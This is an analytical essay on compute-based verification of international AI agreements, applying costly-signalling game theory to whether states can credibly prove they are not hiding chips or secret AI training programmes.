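# Costly signalling and deception in compute-based verification: can hiding a secret AI weapons programme be made expensive?

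## What would a state hide, and what would others measure?

Compute-based verification is a proposed way to check whether states are keeping an agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence. Inspectors would track the chips and data centres that AI development needs to judge whether a state is building something it promised not to. The idea borrows from nuclear arms control. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help assess whether it can work.

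Suppose two rival states agree to stop developing AI beyond a certain level. If one carries on in secret, the other gives away the lead and may find out too late to respond. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, warn that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise starts from the premise that restraint makes sense for a state only when it is confident enough that its rival is under restraint too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, predict that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. So an honest state must not only comply but also convince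 a rival that expects it to lie.

### No agreement limits compute yet

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have announced talks about AI but no cap on it. In September their leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

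A second understanding followed in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Counting chips could not verify the promise, because it concerns whether a human gives the order.

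The existing restrictions on chips are American export controls, which Washington tightened again in the week of the November meeting. One state imposes them on another, and they give neither side a right to inspect. No compute limit appears to be in force. This is an inference from these public terms, but a fairly safe one given Kratsios's position. There are many treaty designs, however, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight of them.

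### Why count chips?

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems, or the amount of calculation these perform. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. An agreement can limit either the total FLOP that go into one model or the FLOP per second that the chips in one place can perform.

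States own chips of many makes and ages, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number formats common in training. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site drawing 10 megawatts holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The main reason to measure compute rather than something closer to the actual danger is that the alternatives are worse. Software leaves no outward trace when it runs, which Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) treated as one of the main difficulties. Current science cannot determine a model's purpose from its inner workings. Intentions can change overnight, and a general-purpose model serves whatever end its owner chooses. Chips, by contrast, take up space, draw power and cannot be copied like files. According to the UN Scientific Advisory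 Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, frontier AI requires them, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Further up the supply chain, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. With so few suppliers, inspectors can start counting chips as they leave the factory.

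That last advantage could fade. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and although Bessent puts it many years behind, verifiers would have to monitor each additional independent producer.

### Two ways to falsify

Baker and colleagues call the inspected party the Prover and the inspecting party the Verifier. A Prover can misreport its compute in two ways. It can run a hidden facility, with chips the Verifier does not know about, or it can give a false account of a declared facility, where the Verifier knows about the chips but not what they do. In a false account, the Prover may leave out some of the chips' work or pass off a forbidden training run as something harmless, such as answering customers' queries.

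A state that hides a facility has to keep the chips, the building, the power supply and the staff out of sight. If it instead lies about what it does at a site others can see, it has to deceive whatever monitors the agreement has placed there.

A cheat will pick whichever is safer. Baker and colleagues draw the consequence that the chance of catching a violation equals the chance along the weakest route:

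p = min(p_hidden, p_false account)

In a hypothetical example, inspectors would catch 90% of false accounts but only 30% of hidden facilities, so a cheating state would build a hidden facility and face a 30% risk of being caught. Better monitors at declared sites could raise the 90% to 99% without changing that risk. The rule is a simplification, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, because a state could also commit a small violation of each kind and combine the gains.

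Researchers disagree about whether hidden facilities or declared sites are the weaker point in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden facilities to become the weak point as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, since a small site looks like any other building. They consider declared sites manageable, because inspectors who doubt their instruments can always have the power cut. But cutting the power also ends the permitted uses of the chips, which is a lot to give up to settle a doubt. Baker and colleagues are less confident in the instruments, and judge that a capable state could probably get around monitoring devices on or near the chips until much more research has gone into them.

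### What a limit could look like

The proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is among the strictest and most specific. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

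These thresholds are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover repeating that training run even though anyone can already download the model. Scher and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

An owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could secretly carry out a training run that should have had approval, but would need years to break the ban on larger runs. At full nominal speed, the chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the approval threshold, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the limit set by the ban. Real training runs often get less than half of nominal speed, which would more than double these times. With 10,000 H100s, a state could reach the limit in little more than a day at nominal speed. At 40% of that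 speed, a hundred days would yield about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty-five times the limit. To commit a serious violation under this proposal, a state has to hide something on the scale of the 10-megawatt site, or disguise the work of one it has declared.

AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a different kind of deal, reached in 2029, in which the two powers make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. A state that cheated would have to hide research as well as chips.

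### What computing power does not reveal

Compute is a proxy for capability, but a poor one for some military uses of AI. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications. Software that guides a drone to its target need not come from a giant data centre. Checking such weapons requires different methods. Under Mittelsteadt's proposals, inspectors would open up the part of the machine that fires and trace whether its commands could come from an algorithm.

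A second gap is that a trained model is easy to copy. Its weights, the set of numbers that training produces, take up about one terabyte for the largest open models, which fits on an ordinary disk. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) observes that training routinely leaves copies on many chips, and that no one has a way of proving to another state that every copy is gone. It adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Large-scale compute is evidence of training, and most of that evidence can disappear once training ends, while the weights remain. Inspectors who arrive after the run can therefore count every chip correctly and still miss the weights.

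The capability that a given amount of compute can produce also keeps rising. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year, and Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold. Even at the slower rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms.

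A state can also save compute by building on someone else's trained model. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can appear to save even more. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compares a small distilled model with a much larger one on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The small model scored 86% and the large one 85.7%, although the large one used nearly 60,000 times as much training compute.

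That ratio leaves out the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into DeepSeek-R1, a version of which served as the small model's teacher. If that compute were counted, the larger model would have needed more than 10²⁹ FLOP, far beyond any known training run. The ratio therefore applies only to a state that already has a strong model to learn from, and doesn't show how much compute the first such model takes.

Running a model for longer on each problem raises its performance without extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this the main way of producing new capability at the frontier today, and a limit on training compute does not restrict it. Barnett accepts this but adds that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of running time, it may again require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

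When verification measures compute, "AI weapons programme" can therefore cover the secret development, against an agreement, of large general-purpose models that would give a state a military advantage, for instance in cyberattack, weapons design or speeding up AI research itself. The term cannot cover every military use of AI. Baker and colleagues hope to verify activity on the scale of thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and a hidden programme in this sense is at least that big.

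Verification can still work if it misses smaller violations. Mittelsteadt uses a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted verification to catch any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Even checks that fall short of this standard may deter a state that cannot be sure of evading them.

### The terms of the game

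In game theory, the *players* are the decision-makers, here the inspected state and its rival. A *payoff* is how well a player does in the end, with gains and losses on one scale. A player's *type* is a characteristic that the others cannot see directly, such as whether a state complies or cheats. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice, given what each has reason to believe about the others.

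Suppose a landlord cannot tell careful tenants from careless ones, and either type would value her flat at $500 more than the next best. She asks for a large deposit, of which a careful tenant expects to lose $50 and a careless one $900. The careful tenant pays, because he expects to end up $450 ahead, and the careless tenant doesn't, because he would expect to end up $400 behind. The landlord can then correctly infer that whoever pays is careful. This is a *separating* equilibrium, in which the two types act differently and so reveal which type they are. The deposit is a *costly signal*, and it works because it costs the two types different amounts. If both expected to lose $900, neither would pay and she would learn nothing about which was careful.

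If the deposit is so small that the careless tenant expects to lose only $200, both types pay it. The landlord still lets the flat if most tenants in town are careful, but she learns nothing about this particular tenant. This is called a *pooling* equilibrium. Under an AI agreement between two states, each state is both landlord and tenant, and its declaration of compute is the deposit. If a cheat can make its data centres look like those of an honest state for little money, both types submit the same declaration, and the rival remains as suspicious as before.

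## When does a costly signal tell an honest state from a cheat?

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a state is obeying a compute limit, and the state then announces that it complies. An honest state would announce this because it is true, and a cheat would announce it because confessing would forfeit whatever it hoped to gain. Since both would say the same thing, the rival's estimate stays at 60%. Game theorists call such costless statements *cheap talk*. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) similarly argues that an AI company's declared commitment to behave ethically cannot on its own signal that it intends to.

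*Cheap talk when interests conflict* presents an exception, a model in which low-cost signals remain honest despite a conflict of interest if the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, presumably because a liar risks losing later dealings. According to *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, leaders who want to cooperate can also sometimes reveal this just by saying so, if businesses make expensive changes in expectation of cooperation. Neither exception helps much against a state that expects its secret programme to settle the contest before anyone finds out.

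### The separating condition

Labour economics supplies the standard account of how costs can make a claim credible when words alone cannot. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. In his example, an unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive one is worth 2. Education makes neither of them more productive, but y units of it cost the unproductive worker y and the productive worker only y/2.

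The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. An unproductive worker who studies ends up with 2 − y*, so he won't study if y* is above 1. A productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. The employer's belief that educated workers are productive is then correct, even though their education taught them nothing useful.

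For states, let B be what a state gains if its rival trusts it, and c what the signal costs it. The types separate when

c_honest < B_honest and c_cheat > B_cheat

The landlord's large deposit met both conditions. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to either type of state, and the signal costs an honest state 2 and a cheat 14. The honest state gains 8 by sending the signal and the cheat would lose 4, so only the honest state sends it.

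Spence's workers all valued the higher wage equally, but under an AI agreement a cheat probably values trust more than an honest state does. If a trusting rival holds back its own AI development, the honest state gains safety, while the cheat gains a lead. If trust is worth 18 to the cheat and everything else is as before, the signal costs the cheat 14 and leaves it 4 ahead. It therefore sends the same signal as the honest state, and the rival's estimate returns to 60%.

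Negotiators could respond by asking for more of the signal, for instance three open data centres instead of two. If both costs rise in proportion, the honest state now pays 3 and the cheat 21, and the types separate again. This remedy works only if

c_cheat / c_honest > B_cheat / B_honest

In the example, the cost ratio is 7, well above the gain ratio of 1.8. If the original signal had cost the honest state 9 instead of 2, the cost ratio would have been about 1.6, and no amount of the signal would have worked. Enough of it to cost the cheat more than 18 would have cost the honest state more than 11, which exceeds the 10 it gains from being trusted.

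Even when a signal costs cheats sufficiently more than honest states, it may fail to separate them. Spence imagines that education comes only in blocks of one or three units. One unit is too little to deter the unproductive, and three are too expensive for the productive. Treaty measures also come in blocks, and negotiators may find none that deters cheats without deterring honest states. Spence also describes pooling equilibria, in which everyone buys the signal because employers assume that anyone without it is unproductive. Treaty signatures can become uninformative in the same way, if every state signs because abstaining would look suspicious.

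### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can make a threat or commitment believable. The leader can *sink costs* by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilising troops. Or the leader can *tie hands* by arranging to suffer later if the state does not follow through, usually because voters or other domestic audiences would punish the leader for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that mobilisation does both, since the state pays for it whatever happens and it also improves the odds of winning. When he models the two effects together, bluffing becomes possible.

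Sunk costs are much less useful for showing restraint than for showing resolve. In a crisis over territory, a state that cares a great deal about the land gains more from being believed than one that cares little, so it may pay a cost that the other would not. Under a compute limit, a cheat gains more from being believed than an honest state does. A state might publicly burn money to prove that it is honest. In the example above, an honest state would burn up to 10 for its rival's trust and a cheat up to 18. Both types would therefore be willing to burn 5, while burning 12 would be worse than useless as proof of honesty because only a cheat would do it.

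Tied-hands signals are better suited to telling an honest state from a cheat. A leader who publicly signs an agreement and stakes a reputation on it loses almost nothing if the state complies, but suffers if the state cheats and the breach comes out. The cheat's expected loss therefore depends on the chance of discovery. If disgrace would mean a loss of 30 and there is a 30% chance of it, the expected loss is 9, which is only half of what trust is worth to the cheat. The signal also depends on an audience that would punish the breach. Voters who would punish a leader for backing down in a crisis might forgive one for deceiving a rival.

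### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020) noted in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the cost falls due and in whether it depends on what the state does next. A state bears a sunk cost now, whatever it does next, and a tied-hands cost later, only if it breaks its word. That leaves two other combinations. *Installment costs* fall due later whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. *Reducible costs* fall due now, but the state can offset them by keeping its word. The tenant's deposit is a reducible cost, since a careful tenant gets most of it back.

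Quek's best example of a reducible cost comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the naval base at Guantanamo. The evacuation did not cost much and did nothing to help win a war, but it would have made a war less costly, so it made more sense for a president who was prepared to fight. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Nikita Khrushchev received that report shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement.

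*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four categories to AI. The last column below shows how the separating condition applies to the brief's examples for a state under a compute limit.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | CSET's examples for AI | Does a cheat pay more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does next | Registration and licensing of algorithms; investment in testing facilities | Not by itself |
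| Installment | Later, whatever it does next | Sustained verification; accounting for AI chips in data centres | Only if the checks make lying harder |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments; votes in international bodies | Yes, if someone discovers the breach |
| Reducible | Now, but it can offset the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Only if a cheat can offset less of it |

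The categories describe when a state pays and on what condition, but not whether an honest state and a cheat pay different amounts. Spence's condition depends on that difference. For example, two chip-accounting schemes could both be installment costs with the same annual budget, but only one might make it hard to leave chips out.

Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a story in which one country threatens another with war over territory. He varied the kind of cost and its size (from 0 to 10), and asked how likely the threatening country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

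| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost increased credibility only when the country could recover it. For installment costs, even the difference in credibility between no cost and a high one was not statistically significant. This is awkward for verification because much of it consists of payments spread over years.

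However, the scores are not a sound basis for ranking the four kinds. A threat with a cost of 0 is the same threat in every row, yet its score ranges from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of each version must have mattered a good deal. The participants were also judging threats, and they might judge a promise of restraint differently.

### The cost should fall on the liar

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), and Spence borrowed the terms. Spence used *signal* for an observable characteristic that the sender can change, such as education, and *index* for one that the sender cannot change, such as age. An observer can rely on an index without asking about the sender's motives.

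Some traits can be changed in principle but behave like indices in practice. In Spence's example, someone who wants a loan could buy a house to look creditworthy, but the expense would far exceed the benefit, so lenders can trust home ownership as a sign of creditworthiness. A state can likewise change its visible computing power, and verification would succeed if it made falsification so expensive that others could trust the declared figures as they would an index.

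None of this requires honest states to spend much. Biologists spent decades on a similar question about animals. A peacock's tail is a burden, and the usual explanation is that only a male of high quality can afford a large one. Many concluded that a signal has to be wasteful to be honest. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that it doesn't. In their simplest model an animal of quality q sends a signal s, which claims a certain quality, at a cost of

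D(q, s) = 0 if s ≤ q, and infinite if s > q

In an example from Lachmann and colleagues, an animal can claim any quality up to its own without penalty, but dies if it claims more. Every animal wants to look as good as possible, so each claims exactly its true quality. The penalty keeps them honest even though no animal incurs it. They also find that honest signals can have almost no cost when the cost rises smoothly, provided that it rises steeply just beyond the truth.

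Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They show that the cost to honest signallers in equilibrium doesn't affect whether honesty is stable. This cost can even be negative, meaning that the signal itself benefits them. For example, an honest state might benefit from a chip register that also helped it trace stolen hardware.

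In nature, a low-cost honest signal usually depends on others being able to check it. Male sparrows have a black bib whose size indicates how well they fight. A big bib takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows can test the signal by coming closer or starting a fight, and they attack birds that exaggerate. A peahen cannot inspect a male's genes, so she has to rely on his costly tail. Lachmann and colleagues predict low-cost signals where interests coincide or receivers can verify the claim. They expect costly signals in one-off encounters, for claims that nobody can check, and where a lie gains more than punishment is likely to take away.

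A declaration of compute can be a reliable signal, like a sparrow's bib, if inspectors can test it and other states respond severely enough to a lie. In the model in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, harsh punishment of liars keeps signals reliable, while deception persists under milder penalties.

Lachmann and colleagues add two points that bear on the design of an agreement. The first is that if sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds get into costly fights too. Likewise, inspectors who raise false alarms increase the cost to honest states and make them more likely to stop cooperating.

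It also matters who controls the cost. If the cost lies in producing the signal, evolution favours animals that produce it more cheaply, and the signal may lose its meaning. The signaller cannot lower a cost that receivers impose. Similarly, a cheating state can look for cheaper camouflage, and should get better at it with practice, but it cannot decide how its rival will respond if it finds the programme. It can only try to make discovery less likely.

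A well-designed check costs an honest state little and a liar a lot. Burning money can't tell them apart because it costs both the same, and neither can stating peaceful aims, which costs nothing. In a real agreement, the liar's cost would not jump from nothing to infinity, as it does in the simplest model, because it may grow with the size of the lie.

### Starting small

An honest state may hesitate to restrain itself first, because doing so leaves it exposed if the other side is cheating. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. He applies this argument to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

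*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) assigns payoffs to the game. If both states cooperate, a benign state gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. If a state exploits the other's cooperation, it gets 1 if it is benign and 2 if it is hostile, and the exploited state gets −1. If neither cooperates, both get 0. They play twice, and the first round has α times the stakes of the second. The first round's stakes have to be small enough for a benign state to risk cooperating, but large enough that a hostile state would rather exploit the other at once than cooperate and wait for the larger second round.

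These payoffs make it possible to work out the right size. Let t be the probability, below one half, that each state initially assigns to the other being benign. Suppose that benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not, and that both sides know this. A hostile state that shows its colours immediately gets 2αt on average and nothing in the second round. If it cooperates first and betrays later, it gets α(2t − 1) + 2t. Betraying at once is better if α is above 2t. By the same method, a benign state prefers to cooperate from the start if α is below 2t/(1 − 2t). The types therefore separate when

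2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t)

If each state gives the other a one-in-three chance of being benign, the stakes of the first step can be between two-thirds and twice those of the second. At one in ten, they must be between 0.20 and 0.25 times those of the second. Kydd maintains that a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other, and in this game he is right. But two states that each assume the other is hiding chips would have a very narrow range to choose from, and nobody can measure the stakes of a real concession that precisely.

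Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them students, play the game for money. Larger first steps were better evidence that a player was benign. Of the players who cooperated in the first round, fewer than 60% were benign at the lowest stakes and almost 85% at the highest. But when initial trust was low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes, where the theory predicts the best results. Students playing for about a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but Yoder and Haynes deliberately made the conditions favourable to the theory, so these failures are still some evidence against it.

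A comparable first step on compute might be to move a tenth of a country's AI chips into monitored buildings. An honest state could still use those chips for permitted work, but a cheat could no longer use them for forbidden work. That loss would matter to the cheat if it needed those particular chips, but hardly at all if its secret programme ran on others.

### Which acts would qualify?

A state that opens data centres of its own choosing exposes some of their secrets. A cheat with a hidden facility elsewhere loses no more by this than an honest state does, because it can choose sites where nothing forbidden is happening. The invitation is some evidence about the sites that inspectors see, if they can tell what the chips are doing, but it does not separate honest states from cheats. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that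 as long as large secret projects are possible, others will suspect a government even after it has shown some of its projects to be harmless.

Registering chips is a weak signal for a similar reason. Filling in the register is about equally easy for both types, and leaving chips out takes no extra effort. This changes if somebody else has counted the chips. Suppose that factory and customs records show a country receiving a million H100-equivalents, and its register lists 950,000. The missing 50,000 would fill five 10-megawatt sites, and the government has to account for them. An honest state can point to broken or re-exported chips. A cheat has to forge that evidence, or must have obtained its hidden chips outside the records. Either is harder and more expensive than leaving chips off the register. Registration can therefore tell an honest state from a cheat where an independent count exists.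 It would lose much of its value in a country that made its own advanced chips and kept its production figures secret.

Surprise inspection comes closest to meeting the condition, if the inspectors choose the time and may also visit undeclared places. Whether accepting it is a costly signal depends on how likely they are to find a hidden programme. Suppose that either type would lose 3 through disruption and exposed secrets. A cheat also runs a 40% risk that inspectors find its programme, which would leave it 40 worse off than if the programme had stayed hidden. Its expected loss is 3 + 0.4 × 40 = 19, just above the 18 that trust is worth to it. The cheat therefore refuses and the honest state accepts, so the rival can tell them apart by their answers alone. If the risk of discovery is 30%, the cheat's expected loss falls to 15 and it accepts too. The rival then learns nothing from the acceptance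 and has to wait for the inspectors' findings.

Brundage suggests another measure that would mainly burden liars, a global system of rewards for people who report false claims about AI. One of his examples is a secret data centre built with black-market chips. An honest state would have little to fear apart from malicious reports and leaks of legitimate secrets, while a cheat would have to worry that any engineer or electrician on the project might report it. But witnesses need protection, especially in military programmes, and a government's promise not to punish them may itself be cheap talk.

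A refusal to admit inspectors is harder to interpret than an acceptance. CSET warns of a tension between transparency and security. In the example's terms, an honest state that would lose more than 10 if its secrets were exposed refuses inspectors, just as a cheat does.

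## What happens when a report can be falsified at a price?

A state either admits inspectors or refuses them, but it can falsify a declaration of compute by any amount. A state that owns a million H100-equivalents could declare 990,000 or 500,000. We can use the separating condition to work out when a cheat won't copy an honest state's signal, but not how big a lie the cheat will choose, or how much a rival can learn from a figure that it expects to be somewhat false. Economists have studied these questions since the 1970s, mostly as they apply to borrowers, managers and insurance customers.

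### When checking costs money

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a business owner who alone knows how much the business has earned. An investor can learn the true figure only through an audit, which is always accurate but costs the owner money. The two agree in advance what the owner will pay and when an audit will take place.

Without an audit the payment cannot depend on earnings, because the owner would always report whichever figure let him pay least. The best contract therefore looks like ordinary debt. The owner pays a fixed sum without an audit in good times, but if he declares in bad times that he cannot pay it, he is audited and pays less. He never gains by lying under this contract, so he reports truthfully.

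Random audits can do better still. Suppose a business earns either 100 or 20, and its owner pays 50 if he reports 100 and 10 if he reports 20. If he earns 100 but reports 20, he loses the full 100 if an auditor catches him. An owner who cares only about his average result stops lying once auditors check about 45% of the low reports, which saves the cost of auditing the rest. Later models, which *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) surveys, add limited audit budgets and fines.

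The auditors check low reports because a liar wants to send those. A cheat under a compute limit also wants to appear to have little, so inspectors have most reason to check low declarations. But Townsend's audit reveals everything, whereas an inspector who visits every declared data centre still hasn't seen any undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats locating compute as a possible precondition for many other kinds of verification.

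Townsend's result also requires the investor to carry out audits even when he expects them to confirm an honest report. In Shaver (2025), *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, the receiver decides whether to pay for a check only after getting the message. Senders above a threshold tell the truth, those below it pretend to be above it, and the receiver checks only some of the messages. Inspectors are in a similar position if they can cancel an expensive visit because a declaration looks plausible. An agreement that fixes the number of visits in advance would remove that discretion.

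A cheat can also make the checks more expensive. *Hardball and the soft touch* studies insurance customers who spend money to make their losses harder to verify. The best contracts discourage this partly by paying more than the loss when it is easy to monitor. A compute agreement could similarly allow more chips in facilities that are easy to inspect.

### When lying costs money

*Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) puts the cost on the liar instead. Both parties to a contract see a figure for one party's income, but that party can falsify it at a cost. The contract's terms then have to make lying unprofitable.

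For a broad class of costs, the best contract that prevents all falsification keeps payments constant over low incomes and, above some point, raises them by less than one unit for each extra unit of reported income. If hiding a dollar of income costs 60 cents and reduces the payment by only 50 cents, there is no reason to hide it. But such a contract provides less insurance against a bad year. Lacker and Weinberg find that the best contract overall may therefore allow some falsification, though not at the highest incomes.

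*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who has a type between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to think it is higher than it is. There is no audit or contract, but lying is costly, and the cost rises at an increasing rate as the claim moves further from the truth. Kartik proves that almost every sender exaggerates, however expensive lying is. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so she is not systematically deceived.

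Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of teaching notes, describes a manager who can overstate a firm's value by b at a cost of (c/2)b². He chooses b = 1/c, and investors subtract 1/c from his report. Suppose the firm is worth 100 and c is 0.1. The manager spends 5 to report 110, and investors correctly conclude that the firm is worth 100. He still overstates the value because investors would value the firm at 90 if he reported 100.

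The investors can recover the exact truth because the manager always has room to exaggerate. Kartik et al. (2007) show that full revelation is possible at any lying cost, however small, if there is no highest type. With a highest type, senders near the top run out of room and make the same maximum claim. In Kartik's worked example, the share of types that can reveal themselves is at most

1 − (1 − e^(−r)) / r

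where r is the intensity of the lying cost divided by the sender's bias. The share is 37% when r is 1 and 90% when r is 10. It never reaches 100%.

Under a compute limit, the direction of misreporting reverses, because a state wants to appear to have less forbidden compute than it has. It cannot declare less than zero, so states with none and states with a little will both declare zero. A rival that sees this declaration can infer that the amount is probably small, but an honest state cannot set itself apart by declaring a lower number.

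The rival's correction is also less useful here than in Kartik's model. To correct a declaration, the rival has to know how much lying costs that state. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) describes related models in which people's skill at gaming a test is private, and results tend to reveal more about that skill and less about what the test is meant to measure. More importantly, Kartik's sender gains only by influencing what the receiver does, whereas a state can keep using hidden chips even if the rival has guessed how many there are.

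### How much would a state hide?

A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, treats hidden compute as valuable in itself. A state hides x units worth v each, at a cost of (a/2)x². Its net gain is

vx − (a/2)x²

Once x units are hidden, hiding the next one costs about ax, so the state keeps hiding units until ax equals v. This gives x* = v/a and a net gain of v²/(2a). The table also shows the case where hiding anything at all requires a fixed cost of 3.

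| Value of each unit (v) | How steeply the cost rises (a) | Units hidden | Net gain | Net gain after a fixed cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1, so it hides nothing |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2, so it hides nothing |

Without the fixed cost, doubling a halves both the amount of compute the state hides and its net gain, but the state still cheats. Even at a = 20, it would hide 0.2 units for a net gain of 0.4, because hiding the first small amount of compute costs almost nothing.

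Halving v shrinks the lie as much as doubling a does, but it cuts the net gain to a quarter rather than a half. Insurers lower v when they cannot audit. Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, find that the best settlement strategy systematically underpays claims at the margin, so that exaggerating a loss earns less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that, in AI agreements, verification that makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead also reduces the expected value of defecting.

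A fixed cost deters the state whenever it exceeds v²/(2a), so a fixed cost of 3 deters at a = 4 but not at a = 2. In Severinov and Tam (2019), *Screening Under Fixed Cost of Misrepresentation*, lying costs the same whatever its size, so small lies are never worthwhile. But a fixed cost doesn't reduce how much an undeterred state hides. At a = 2 the state pays the 3 and still hides 2 units. A state that already runs secret military sites may also have paid much of the fixed cost before the agreement begins.

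Severinov and Tam think real lying costs probably have both a fixed and a variable part. The experiments they cite have conflicting results on whether people find large lies harder to tell than small ones. They concern personal reluctance to lie, so they are weak evidence about governments. Hiding a data centre still plausibly involves both kinds of cost, because it needs a cover story whatever its size and more power and cooling as it grows.

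Small violations may also be pointless because a hidden programme achieves nothing below some minimum useful size, x₀. The variable cost of reaching that size is (a/2)x₀². Suppose a is 4, v is 4 and x₀ is 3. Without this minimum, the state would hide one unit, which is now too small to be useful. Hiding three units would be worth 12 and cost 18, so the state hides nothing, even without a fixed cost.

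Halving x₀ to 1.5 cuts the variable cost to a quarter, from 18 to 4.5. If x₀ has fallen because better algorithms let 1.5 units do the work of 3, the programme is still worth 12. The state then gains at least 7.5 before the fixed cost, so a fixed cost of 3 no longer deters it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that more efficient algorithms may make building highly capable AI harder to monitor, but adds that frontier AI may still need large clusters. Both could be true, because the smallest cluster needed for a fixed dangerous capability can shrink while the smallest needed to keep up with the leaders does not.

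### Does hiding more get harder?

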